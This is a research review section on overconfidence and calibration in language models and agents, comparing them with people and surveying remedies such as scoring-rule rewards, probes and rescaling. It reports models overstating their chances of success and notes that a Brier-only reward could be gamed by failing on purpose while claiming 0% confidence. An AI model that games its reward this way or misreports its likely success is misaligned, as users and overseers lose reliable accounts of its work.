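A sentence or two in the prompt can change an agent's risk-taking more than the choice of model does in many of these tests. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (November 2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play a foraging game with nine locations, each worth the square of its number in points, from 1 to 81. A predator attacked more often at the higher locations, and each attack took away ten points. The agents had to learn the chances of an attack from experience. Each agent had one of three personas and played 120 rounds alone before playing in a pair.

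| What the persona believed | Average location | Rounds with an attack | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best choice has the highest average payoff | 3.1 | 15% | 7.7 |
| Risk and safety matter about equally | 4.5 | 27% | 12.1 |
| Taking risks is generally worthwhile | 7.2 | 58% | 14.7 |

The persona described as risk-neutral, meaning that it should seek the highest average payoff, earned the least. Okada and colleagues labelled it "averse" because of how it behaved. The bold persona suffered four times as many attacks but earned nearly twice as much. In this game, risky play was usually the better choice, and too much caution reduced earnings more than too much risk.

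The agents then played 60 rounds in pairs. The midpoint of their two choices determined the location, and after each round they divided the credit or blame. Agents moved towards their partners' choices, as people do, and claimed slightly more credit for successes than blame for failures. People who showed more of this bias gave less weight to their partner's preferences, but among agents this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the distance between the partners' choices. How agents divided responsibility was therefore little guide to how willing they were to compromise. Their answers still bore some relation to their choices, since they accepted more responsibility when they had made the riskier one. But they split responsibility equally in 74% of rounds, and the study tested only one model.

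Giving a model a persona does not always change its risk-taking as intended. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) found that telling GPT-4 to be more or less averse to risk did not reliably change its choices, and that asking it to play a teenager or a senior citizen left its risk aversion unchanged.

### Recording what the agent expects

Risky play is weak evidence of overconfidence unless researchers also record what the agent expects, because a target, a persona or a risk-neutral strategy can all produce large bets. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, recorded GPT-4.1's expectations on three slot machines. The reward the model expected averaged +2.55 in rounds when it played and −9.58 when it stopped. On average, a player would break even on one machine and lose 30% of each bet on another, so a positive expectation on either would be too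 optimistic.

The other gambling studies lack this kind of evidence, but it has problems. The model gave its decision before its expectation in the same response, so it may have chosen a number to match the decision. The averages also combine three personas with very different instructions. A rich persona with $10,000, told to avoid unnecessary risk, played 1.1 rounds on average, while a poor one with $50, told to take calculated risks, played 37.4. The word "confidence" was also ambiguous, as the model reported more of it when it stopped than when it played, apparently because it was rating its decision rather than its chance of winning.

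Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, separated belief from choice more carefully. They had six models rate the danger in simulated drone flights, medical cases and investments, then choose how cautiously to act. This let them compare how boldly different models acted when they gave the same danger rating. Five models ranked in the same order from boldest to most cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments.

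## How language models compare with people

Models were overconfident in most of the tests described so far, but people might judge themselves no better. Testing this requires giving people and models the same tasks and asking them the same questions about their work, which few studies have done. Most of those studies used short questions and models from 2025 or earlier, and they provide much better evidence about overestimation than about overplacement or overprecision.

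### Estimates before and after a task

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared American adults with free chatbots in five studies. In two of them, participants predicted the winners of football games or Oscars, then estimated how many of their predictions would be correct.

The other three studies asked for an estimate both before and after the task. In a drawing game, participants identified 20 quick sketches. A trivia quiz had 22 questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The last task was a 30-question quiz about an unnamed university, with answers that were not online. One question was whether the women's basketball team had a higher grade average than the men's.

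Participants practised on a few items and saw the correct answers, then estimated their score for the main round. They completed that round without feedback and estimated their score again. Between 110 and 164 people took part in each study. The researchers ran each chatbot 30 times on the drawings and 100 times on each quiz. The table shows average scores and estimates as percentages of the questions.

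| | People | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings: score | 62% | 63% | 5% | – | – |
| Drawings: estimate before | 66% | 66% | 50% | – | – |
| Drawings: estimate after | 64% | 80% | 72% | – | – |
| Trivia: score | 52% | 63% | 45% | 73% | 60% |
| Trivia: estimate before | 51% | 78% | 67% | 64% | 67% |
| Trivia: estimate after | 44% | 78% | 75% | 68% | 62% |
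| University: score | 52% | 54% | 56% | 64% | 47% |
| University: estimate before | 60% | 76% | 59% | 63% | 60% |
| University: estimate after | 56% | 76% | 67% | 68% | 58% |

The difference between people and chatbots was clearest in the drawing game. ChatGPT recognised as many sketches as people did and predicted almost the same score beforehand. In estimates made after the game, people's average overestimate fell from 4 points to 2, while ChatGPT's rose to 18. Gemini recognised about one sketch out of 20. It had predicted ten before the game and estimated 14 afterwards.

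After doing the tasks, people lowered their average estimate of their performance in all three studies, and Claude Haiku lowered its estimate in both of the studies that included it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Sonnet raised theirs every time, though ChatGPT's barely moved on the quizzes. These results are more mixed than Bittel's summary from Carnegie Mellon University suggests. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reported that only people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards.

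People did not always become more accurate when they lowered their estimates. On the trivia quiz, their average estimate was about right at first, but afterwards they thought they had scored lower than they would have by guessing every answer. Sonnet raised its estimate on the same quiz and came closer to its real score. The typical error in a person's estimate fell significantly only in the drawing game, from 2.95 sketches to 2.36. The evidence that people learn about their own performance without feedback therefore comes mainly from that game.

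Averages also make people look better calibrated than they were. Before the trivia quiz, the typical person's estimate was wrong by 3.5 questions, about the same as ChatGPT's 3.4. People's errors went in both directions and mostly cancelled out in the average, while ChatGPT's were nearly all overestimates. A consistent error like ChatGPT's is easier to correct, but only with results from similar tasks. ChatGPT's advance estimates were 15 points too high for trivia, 21 for the university quiz and 4 for the drawings, so subtracting the trivia error would have corrected too little for the university quiz and far too much for the drawings.

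Across five studies, Cash and colleagues made 24 comparisons of how far chatbots' and people's estimates were from their real scores. The chatbots' errors were smaller than people's in 13, larger in seven and not clearly different in four. The Claude models had smaller errors than people in every comparison that included them. These counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a hundred runs of one chatbot are much more alike than a hundred people are. People also had little reason to think hard about their estimates, since an accurate one earned them only 5 or 10 cents.

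Participants also gave their confidence in each answer, so discrimination can be measured. In the drawing game, AUROC was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini. Gemini's confidence ratings therefore separated its better guesses from its worse ones fairly well, even though it vastly overestimated its total. Its AUROC is uncertain, however, because only about 28 of its 600 guesses were correct. On the trivia quiz, AUROC was 0.50 for people, which is no better than chance, and 0.65 for Claude Sonnet.

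Those figures come from pooling everyone's answers, which puts people at a disadvantage. One person's 70% may mean the same as another's 90%, whereas repeated runs of a chatbot use the scale similarly. When Cash and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each person and averaged the results, people's score on the football predictions rose from 0.52 to 0.62. On the university quiz it rose from 0.52 to 0.57, significantly above the 0.53 that both Claude models averaged by the same method. On the trivia quiz it rose only to 0.55, and Sonnet remained clearly ahead.

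### What a drop in confidence means

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, compared people with five models on yes-or-no reasoning problems. They generated the problems automatically so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. People answered 66% correctly and gave an average confidence of 70%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people, but every model was far more overconfident. The models overestimated their accuracy by between 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) and 60 (GPT-3.5).

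At the top of the scale, people did no better than the stronger models. When they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The difference appeared as confidence fell. Let g be the number of points by which accuracy falls for each point by which confidence falls. Then, if the relationship is a straight line,

Gap at confidence c = gap at 100% + (g − 1) × (100 − c)

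The gap widens as confidence falls if the slope g is above 1, and narrows if g is below 1. For people, g was about 0.5. Their gap was 19 points at full confidence but had disappeared at 50% confidence, where they were right 54% of the time. For GPT-4o and o1, g was about 2.5. A model with that slope and the same 19-point gap at full confidence would be right only 56% of the time when it was 90% confident, a gap of 34 points.

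Sun and colleagues compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject are also bad at recognising how little they know. They suggest that a model can't notice what is missing from its training data. A simpler interpretation of the slope is that models use too little of the confidence scale. A drop in confidence from 100% to 90% signals a large drop in accuracy for GPT-4o but a small one for a person. People use too much of the scale, and gave a confidence of 50% for almost 35% of their answers. A user who knew these slopes could correct for either problem.

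Seeing a model's answer can make people more overconfident. In a second experiment, people answered a question, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose by more. Seeing the answer alone added 4.2 points to their overconfidence, which started at about 4 points. Seeing the model's confidence as well added 7.6 points, without a significant further gain in accuracy.

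### Response to difficulty

Models also seem to adjust their confidence to a task's difficulty less than people do. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o science questions at high-school, college and expert level. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o answered 96% of the college biology questions correctly, with a calibration error of 4 points. On expert chemistry, it answered 35% correctly, with a calibration error of 48.5 points. If all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was still about 84%.

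Xu and colleagues took their human data from an experiment that Moore and Healy published in 2008. Between the easy and hard quizzes, students' estimates of their scores fell by almost nine-tenths as much as the scores themselves. But the questions differed from those given to the models, which could explain part of the contrast between models and people. The students scored far lower on the hard quizzes than they would have by guessing among four options, so they were probably not choosing from a list. People who have to supply an answer usually notice when none comes to mind, while people choosing from a list can always find a plausible option.

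GPT-4o's results on questions without a list suggest that the format is not the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues had it answer ten questions at a time and estimate how many it got right. Its estimates averaged 78% on each of two question sets, but it answered 74% of one set correctly and 36% of the other.

Its estimates responded much better to difficulty when the researchers asked how many of the ten questions it could answer, without having it answer them. These estimates averaged 75% for the easier set and 25% for the harder one. The chatbots in the drawing game also made better estimates before they started. However, asking in advance made calibration worse on some easy subjects. Claude 3 Sonnet's error on college biology rose from 4 points to 17 because its estimates became too low.

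Newer reasoning models may adjust their confidence to difficulty more appropriately. On the life-expectancy questions in LifeEval, Michael and colleagues found that the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. They didn't test people, so their results don't show whether reasoning models are now as sensitive to difficulty as people are. In the gambling task with red and blue boxes, people adjusted their bets to the odds more than the models did.

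### Do models rank themselves above people?

Overplacement compares a believed advantage with a real one:

Overplacement = (estimate of own score − estimate of others' score) − (own score − others' score)

Measuring overplacement requires real scores for the others in the comparison, which the studies of models lack. Xu and colleagues had each model answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models gave higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as laymen, while their accuracy barely changed. The researchers call this overplacement towards experts, but their formula subtracts the model's own overestimate from the persona's, which reverses the usual sign.

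A more basic problem is that the "others" were the same model told to play a role. A real layman would presumably answer far fewer expert physics questions correctly than a model told to act like one. The experiment shows that a role in the prompt can change a model's stated confidence without changing its ability. It does not show whether models overrate themselves relative to people.

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to psychological questionnaires with published human results. On a questionnaire about how they make decisions, all the models rated themselves as more rational than people rate themselves. The models' higher ratings might be partly justified, since the stronger models, including GPT-4o, were less prone than people to most of the decision biases in the benchmark.

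One exception was the better-than-average effect, the tendency to rate one's own abilities and traits above those of one's peers. Most models also did worse than people in strategic games, and people were better at several kinds of logical reasoning. These results make a model's high rating of its own rationality harder to justify. But the prompts told models to act like a survey participant, so the answers may describe an imagined person rather than the model.

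*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models on a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all players reason perfectly and expect the others to do the same, they all pick 0. Twenty-one of the models guessed lower when the prompt described their opponents as AI models than when it described them as people. The typical guess was 20 against people and 0 against AI. Kim concludes that these models consider themselves more rational than people.

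But 20 is a sensible guess against people, and a player need not be overconfident to choose it. Kim notes that people's most common guesses in such experiments are around 22 to 33. If the guesses average 30, the winning number is 20, and a player who picks 0 will usually lose.

The evidence that models rank themselves above other AI models is weaker. Only eight of the 21 models had a lower median guess when the prompt described their opponents as AI models "like you" than when it described them as AI models in general. Another 12 already had a median of 0 and could not go lower. Average guesses were lower for 20 of the 21 models, but usually only slightly.

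The debates described earlier offer a better comparison. American college debaters were about as confident of winning as models debating copies of themselves. Unlike the human war-gamers, models have not yet had to predict their rank among other players.

### Overprecision and the expert baseline

No published study seems to have measured overprecision separately from overestimation in people and models on the same task. Michael and colleagues recorded only single probabilities, but they found that models, like people, tend to give round numbers. On LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' confidence figures were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models.

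The best evidence on how experts perform comes from a study that did not test language models. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed about 63,000 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian national security officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. The officials estimated the chance that statements about international affairs were true, such as "NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined".

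When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question. The officials had some relevant knowledge, since statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys were about as overconfident.

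As well as being too certain, the officials seem to have leaned towards believing whatever statement they read. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 points, while the gap for statements they gave a 90% chance was 33 points. If the officials had only been too certain, the two gaps should have been about equal.

Friedman tested this with pairs of opposite statements. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Since one statement in each pair is true and the other false, the two average estimates should add up to 100%. Across 280 pairs, they added up to 110%, or about five points too high for each statement. Those five points are close to half the difference between the 33-point and 22-point gaps, as one would expect if officials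 generally leaned towards answering "true".

Two minutes of training made officials less overconfident. Before the survey, a randomly chosen group read that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. The group's average Brier score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of the other officials, and greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement. The trained officials still did worse than if they had always answered 50%, which would have scored 0.25. They took only one survey, so the study does not show how long the effect lasts.

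Language models could be given the same survey, but they might have learned many of the facts in training. The survey also included some forecasts, on which the officials were even more overconfident. Forecasts of events after a model's training data ends would make a fairer comparison.

Don Moore, who co-wrote the 2008 paper that distinguished the three kinds of overconfidence, has designed a study to measure all three in people and models. Its entry on the Social Science Prediction Platform, *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, describes a game in the style of the television show *Family Feud*. Participants guess how other people answered a survey, then estimate their own performance and that of others. The platform, which collects forecasts of research results before publication, accepted forecasts for this study until 30 November 2026. No results appear to have been published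 by early December.

*Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) proposes a measure of overprecision alone for use in another study. Participants say how likely they think each possible value is. The measure compares the average distance of those values from the centre of the forecast with the same figure for the true distribution. If someone's forecast has an average distance of two units and the true figure is five, they are too certain, even if the centre is exactly right.

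### Forecasting events in the world

Chatbots were better calibrated when Cash and colleagues asked them to predict events. ChatGPT expected 67% of its football predictions to be correct, and 66% were. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, expected 66% and got 57%, while people expected 59% and got 61%. For the nine Oscars, people expected 4.3 correct predictions and got 3.7, ChatGPT expected 5.8 and got 5.2, and Gemini expected 6.1 and averaged 6.1. Each chatbot made football predictions only once a week, for nine or ten weeks, and Oscar predictions 15 times, so small differences are weak evidence. But no gap exceeded nine percentage points, compared with as many as 67 in the drawing game.

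The best bots nearly matched professional forecasters in the summer 2026 results from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Such contests score the probabilities that forecasters give, so badly overconfident bots would have needed much better information than the professionals to come so close.

Despite this success, models may be worse at predicting their own results. A football forecaster can use both teams' records, and the forecaster's skill doesn't affect the outcome of the match. An agent predicting whether it will fix a bug has to judge both the difficulty of the repair and its own ability, usually without a record of its earlier attempts.

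The comparison also mixes different systems. The Metaculus result covers only the best bots, while tests of self-prediction usually include weaker models too. The Metaculus bots were also newer than the chatbots that Cash and colleagues tested. A direct test would compare the same models' calibration when they forecast public events and when they predict their own success on a set of tasks.

### No human baseline for long coding jobs

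The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a human baseline for the long coding tests, which cover the work that agents are built to do. Neither Barkan and colleagues nor Kaddour and colleagues had programmers estimate their chances on the same software repairs. Both studies can show that agents were overconfident, but not that they were more overconfident than programmers would have been.

Programmers might make some of the same mistakes as agents. Hidden tests can check for behaviour that the task description barely mentions, and a person who has written a tidy patch could miss this as easily as an agent. But people who struggle with a repair for hours might become less sure of it, as people did in the drawing game. Results from shorter tasks cannot show how programmers would compare with agents, and people and agents do not always err in the same direction. For example, students underestimated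 how long their theses would take, while agents mostly overestimated their running time.

There is also no human comparison for learning from failure on coding work. Models in the contract experiment learned the result of every contract they accepted, but participants in the drawing game received no feedback during the main round. A programmer who had failed four contracts out of eight might lower their expectations faster than the models did, but nobody seems to have tested this.

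A matched experiment would give programmers and agents the same repairs, files and tools. Both would estimate their chances of success before starting, and again after submitting a patch but before seeing the hidden test results. The programmers would have to be new to the projects, because long experience with a program would give them information the agents lacked. The experiment would also need many programmers, each working on several repairs, to separate a general human tendency from the habits of a few individuals. Paying them would cost far more than running the agents.

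## Where the errors come from and what reduces them

Models may have picked up some of their overconfidence from the human writing they learn from. Researchers have also proposed causes in how developers train and use models, and most of these suggest a remedy. A remedy that improves only calibration is weak evidence for the proposed cause, because lowering every estimate would do the same, so an improvement in discrimination is more informative.

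### Training on human preferences

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score R:

Chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

The developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, this training will raise stated confidence whether or not the answers improve.

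Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for this bias. They added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of a response and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the more confident copy, even when the response was bad. Only the confidence scores differed, so this is strong evidence of bias in the reward models they tested.

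The evidence that this bias causes most of a model's overconfidence is weaker. Models gave more high ratings after preference training, but Llama 3 8B was already very confident before it, so most of its overconfidence must have come from earlier training. Its average confidence on a set of everyday reasoning questions rose only from about 93% to 94%, assuming all its calibration error was overconfidence. Its accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.21 to 0.17. Leng and colleagues describe ordinary preference training as harmful to calibration, but ECE fell in nine of their 12 comparisons for this model.

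They proposed two remedies, neither of which needs a set of correct answers. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other removes the stated confidence before scoring the response, then adjusts the score:

Reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence statement, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. With a confidence of 0.9, a response one point above average gains 0.8 and one that is a point below average loses 0.8.

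On the everyday reasoning questions, the retrained reward model reduced Llama's ECE from 0.17 to 0.12, and the adjusted score reduced it to 0.05. Accuracy barely changed. Both remedies made the model less overconfident, but neither made its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this, was 0.58 with ordinary preference training, 0.56 with the retrained reward model and 0.58 with the adjusted score.

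### Does further training make forecasts more optimistic?

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models about 60 situations, such as a student taking an exam. They asked separately for the probability of the good outcome and of the bad one, then calculated

Score = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

Fourteen models had positive scores, labelled optimistic, ranging from 4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative scores, labelled pessimistic, of −5.1 and −7.7.

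They also compared eleven base models, trained only to predict text, with their chat versions to see what further training does.

| Model family | Pairs compared | Change in score from base to chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | −2.8 |

The Qwen and Llama results are consistent enough to show that further training changes how models estimate probabilities, and that the direction of the change depends on the developer's methods. The Mistral result is weak evidence because the base model gave a readable answer only 11% of the time.

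However, the score measures whether a model overrates whichever outcome the question mentions, as the NATO officials did, rather than whether it is optimistic. The formula simplifies to P(good) + P(bad) − 100, so swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the score. A model that gives a student a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing scores 10, and so does one that gives a 50% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing. A model that gives 80% and 20% scores zero, even if only half of such students pass.

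In the published averages, GPT-5.4-mini gave good outcomes a 57.3% chance and bad ones a 55.8% chance. A 55.8% chance of a bad outcome implies a 44.2% chance of a good one, and averaging 57.3% and 44.2% gives 50.8%. The same calculation for Sonnet gives 47.3%. The models' scores are almost 21 points apart, but their combined estimates differ by only 3.5 points. Because the situations are invented, there are no outcomes to show which model is closer to the truth.

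The result could still help explain overconfidence in agents. In the tests on software repairs, agents were asked for the chance of success, so a model that overrates whatever it is asked about would look overconfident. Sometimes asking for the chance of failure instead would test this. Subtracting that answer from 100% and averaging the result with the estimated chance of success would remove that part of the error.

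Warning a model is less effective. When Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they count as about a third of its excess. The excess arose only when models had to produce their own estimates, and disappeared in all of them when the question stated the relevant rate, such as a college's acceptance rate.

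### Rewards that ignore confidence

Developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as code that must pass tests. The usual reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the model's real chance of success is p and it states a confidence of c, then

Average reward = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A pass-or-fail reward does not depend on the stated confidence c, so a model with a 30% chance of success has the same expected reward whether it says 30% or 99%. Because the reward gives the model no incentive to report doubt or to exaggerate, it is a better explanation for why overconfidence persists than for how it starts. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that pass-or-fail rewards can make calibration worse, which the calculation does not predict.

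A reward based on the Brier score does depend on c. If y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the reward is 1 − (c − y)², then

Average reward = p × [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term contains c, and that term is smallest when c equals p. If the chance of success is 30%, a stated confidence of 30% earns an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.54 for 80% and 0.70 for 0%. Statisticians call a rule a proper scoring rule if stating the true probability earns the highest average reward.

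A model trained only on this reward could earn the maximum of 1 by failing on purpose and stating a 0% chance of success. Adding the ordinary reward for success prevents this. A model that states its true chance of success, p, then earns 1 + p² on average, which rises from 1 for certain failure to 2 for certain success.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem differently. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered a trivia question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and only the rating affected its training. The reward was another proper scoring rule, log(c) for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. This rule penalizes extreme confidence more heavily than the Brier score does. When stated confidence in a wrong answer rises from 90% to 99%, the penalty doubles, while the Brier penalty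 rises by about a fifth.

After training on trivia, the model also answered medical exam questions and everyday reasoning questions, with no further training.

| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Medical exam | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Everyday reasoning | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Accuracy on the trivia questions stayed at 63%. Training lowered the model's confidence, and the rise in AUROC shows that it also made that confidence a better guide to which answers were correct. Some of the improvement carried over to new subjects, but calibration on the everyday questions did not improve. Users would still need to check such a model's calibration on their own tasks.

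On the same trivia questions, Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested models trained with the two remedies for biased reward models. These models had ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36, about the same as the untrained Llama model. This suggests that rewarding calibration directly works better than removing a bias towards confidence, at least for short factual answers. All the models trained with the new reward had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

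### Training agents on their own outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used a Brier reward to train an agent based on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The agent carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At every step, it chose an action and estimated the probability that it would complete the task. It made six attempts at each task during training, and the reward scored every estimate in an attempt against that attempt's result.

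The table compares the untrained agent, a control trained only to complete tasks and state its confidence in the right format, and four versions of the new training.

| | Untrained | Control | With Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20% | 19% | 19–20% |
| ECE over all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| AUROC over the first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Success rate for the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |

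The control barely differed from the untrained agent, so the Brier reward probably caused the improvement. But the large fall in ECE makes the improvement look bigger than it was. Failed attempts took many more steps than successful ones, so only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. The untrained agent's average confidence was 48%, and training lowered it to between 8% and 16%. Over all steps, an agent that always stated the success rate as its confidence would have had a Brier score of about 0.054, compared with 0.044 to 0.054 for the trained agents. Over the first three steps, it would have scored about 0.16, compared with 0.137 to 0.157.

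The agent mainly got better at recognising difficult tasks. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterwards, with no significant improvement. Few tasks had both kinds of attempt, so the comparison could have missed a small improvement. A user could rely on the trained agent's confidence to decide which tasks to give to a person, but not which attempts to stop.

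The evidence on new tasks is limited. Hathidara tested the agent on household tasks it had not trained on, but did not test a trained agent in a different environment. A second experiment repeated the training in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. There the agent became better at telling good attempts from bad ones in the first three steps, but a control could not show whether the Brier reward caused the improvement. A third experiment, on a simulated shopping site, was inconclusive because the agents completed less than 2% of the tasks.

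### Information that models do not state

A model may contain better information about its chances than the number it gives. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for this information in models' activations, the internal numbers that a model calculates as it processes text. They recorded the activations after a model had read a question but before it began to answer. They then averaged them separately for the questions it went on to get right and wrong:

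Direction = average activations for right answers − average activations for wrong answers

The model is more likely to answer a new question correctly the further the question's activations lie along this direction. This tool, called a linear probe, requires access to the model's internals, so users of most commercial models cannot apply it.

The researchers trained probes for six open models on trivia questions and tested them on five other question sets. They compared the probes with the models' stated confidence and with an outside predictor that used the text of the question but not the model's activations. The table gives AUROC for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

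| | Stated confidence | Probe | Outside predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Olympic medals | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Across all six models, the probe beat stated confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about a model's own abilities that the text of the question does not. But on trivia the outside predictor did better than the probe for the other five models, so much of what a probe detects there could be the difficulty of the question. The probe might also do better on new subjects only because activations represent difficulty in a way that transfers better. Testing whether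 one model's activations predict another model's success would help to settle whether the probe detects a model's own abilities or just difficulty.

The probes did little better than chance for every model on mathematical word problems. This matters for agents because a long job is more like a multi-step problem than recalling a fact. The probe reads the activations before the model starts working, when there may be little for it to detect.

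Hathidara found a similar hidden signal in agents, using the probabilities that the untrained model gave to its next words. The more evenly these were spread, the less certain the model was. In recorded runs of the household tasks, this uncertainty predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.52 for stated confidence. The comparison was somewhat unfair to stated confidence, because the agent often left it out and the analysis counted each missing number as 50%. When the agent did state a number, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.61.

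Training can also make a model's stated confidence more informative. On the trivia questions, Bani-Harouni and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 for the trained model's stated confidence and 0.82 for a probe. The model may have learned to report information it already had, although training could also have added new information.

### Missing feedback

People who make many forecasts and learn the results can correct their own bias, but a model usually starts each conversation with no record of its earlier mistakes. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, gave models such a record without changing the models themselves. Each model first played 50 rounds of a game, answering a question with four options and stating its confidence. With c as the stated confidence, it scored

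30 × log₂(4c) if right, and 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3) if wrong

A guess at 25% confidence scores zero. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187. The researchers then put a record of the game before each new question and asked the model to think step by step. The table averages the results for four models on academic, trivia and mathematics questions.

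| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 64% | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Record of the game | 63% | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 78% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Both | 77% | 0.13 | 0.68 |

Most of the improvement came from step-by-step reasoning, partly because it helped models answer correctly. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the mathematics questions rose from 13% to 82% with both treatments, which removed most of its overconfidence there. The record of the game lowered average ECE by about three or four points. It helped less when a model was already well calibrated. For o3-mini, the record alone reduced ECE from 0.10 to 0.08, but AUROC also fell, from 0.72 to 0.68.

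The scoring rule probably isn't what makes the game work. Fang and colleagues also tried a version in which a right answer earned c − 0.25 and a wrong one lost the same amount. If q is the chance of being right, then

Average score = (2q − 1) × (c − 0.25)

The researchers call this scoring rule proper, but it rewards exaggeration, because any player with more than a 50% chance of being right does best by stating the highest confidence allowed. Even so, average expected calibration error (ECE) under this rule was within about one point of the result under the original rule.

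The models may instead have been responding to the record's wording, which labelled them overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Giving models only that label, without the game, would show how much the detailed feedback adds. In the contract experiment too, feedback led some models to accept less work without making them much better at choosing which work to accept.

### Rescaling stated probabilities

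A user who has a record of an agent's past forecasts and results can correct new forecasts without changing the agent. One common method, Platt scaling, fits a curve to the record. For a stated probability p, a version of it is

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

Corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × z + b))

The fitting procedure chooses the values of a and b that best match past results. Lowering b reduces every forecast, and setting a below 1 makes forecasts less extreme. If a is 0.5 and b is −1, stated probabilities of 60%, 80% and 95% become 31%, 42% and 62%.

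Platt scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order whenever a is positive, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. In the study of finished software repairs, for example, it cut GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE to 0.01 but left its AUROC at 0.58. With an AUROC that low, the forecasts barely separate successful patches from failed ones, so the best curve is almost flat and gives every patch about a 35% chance, the overall success rate. That forecast is accurate for a large batch of patches but hardly helps a user choose among them.

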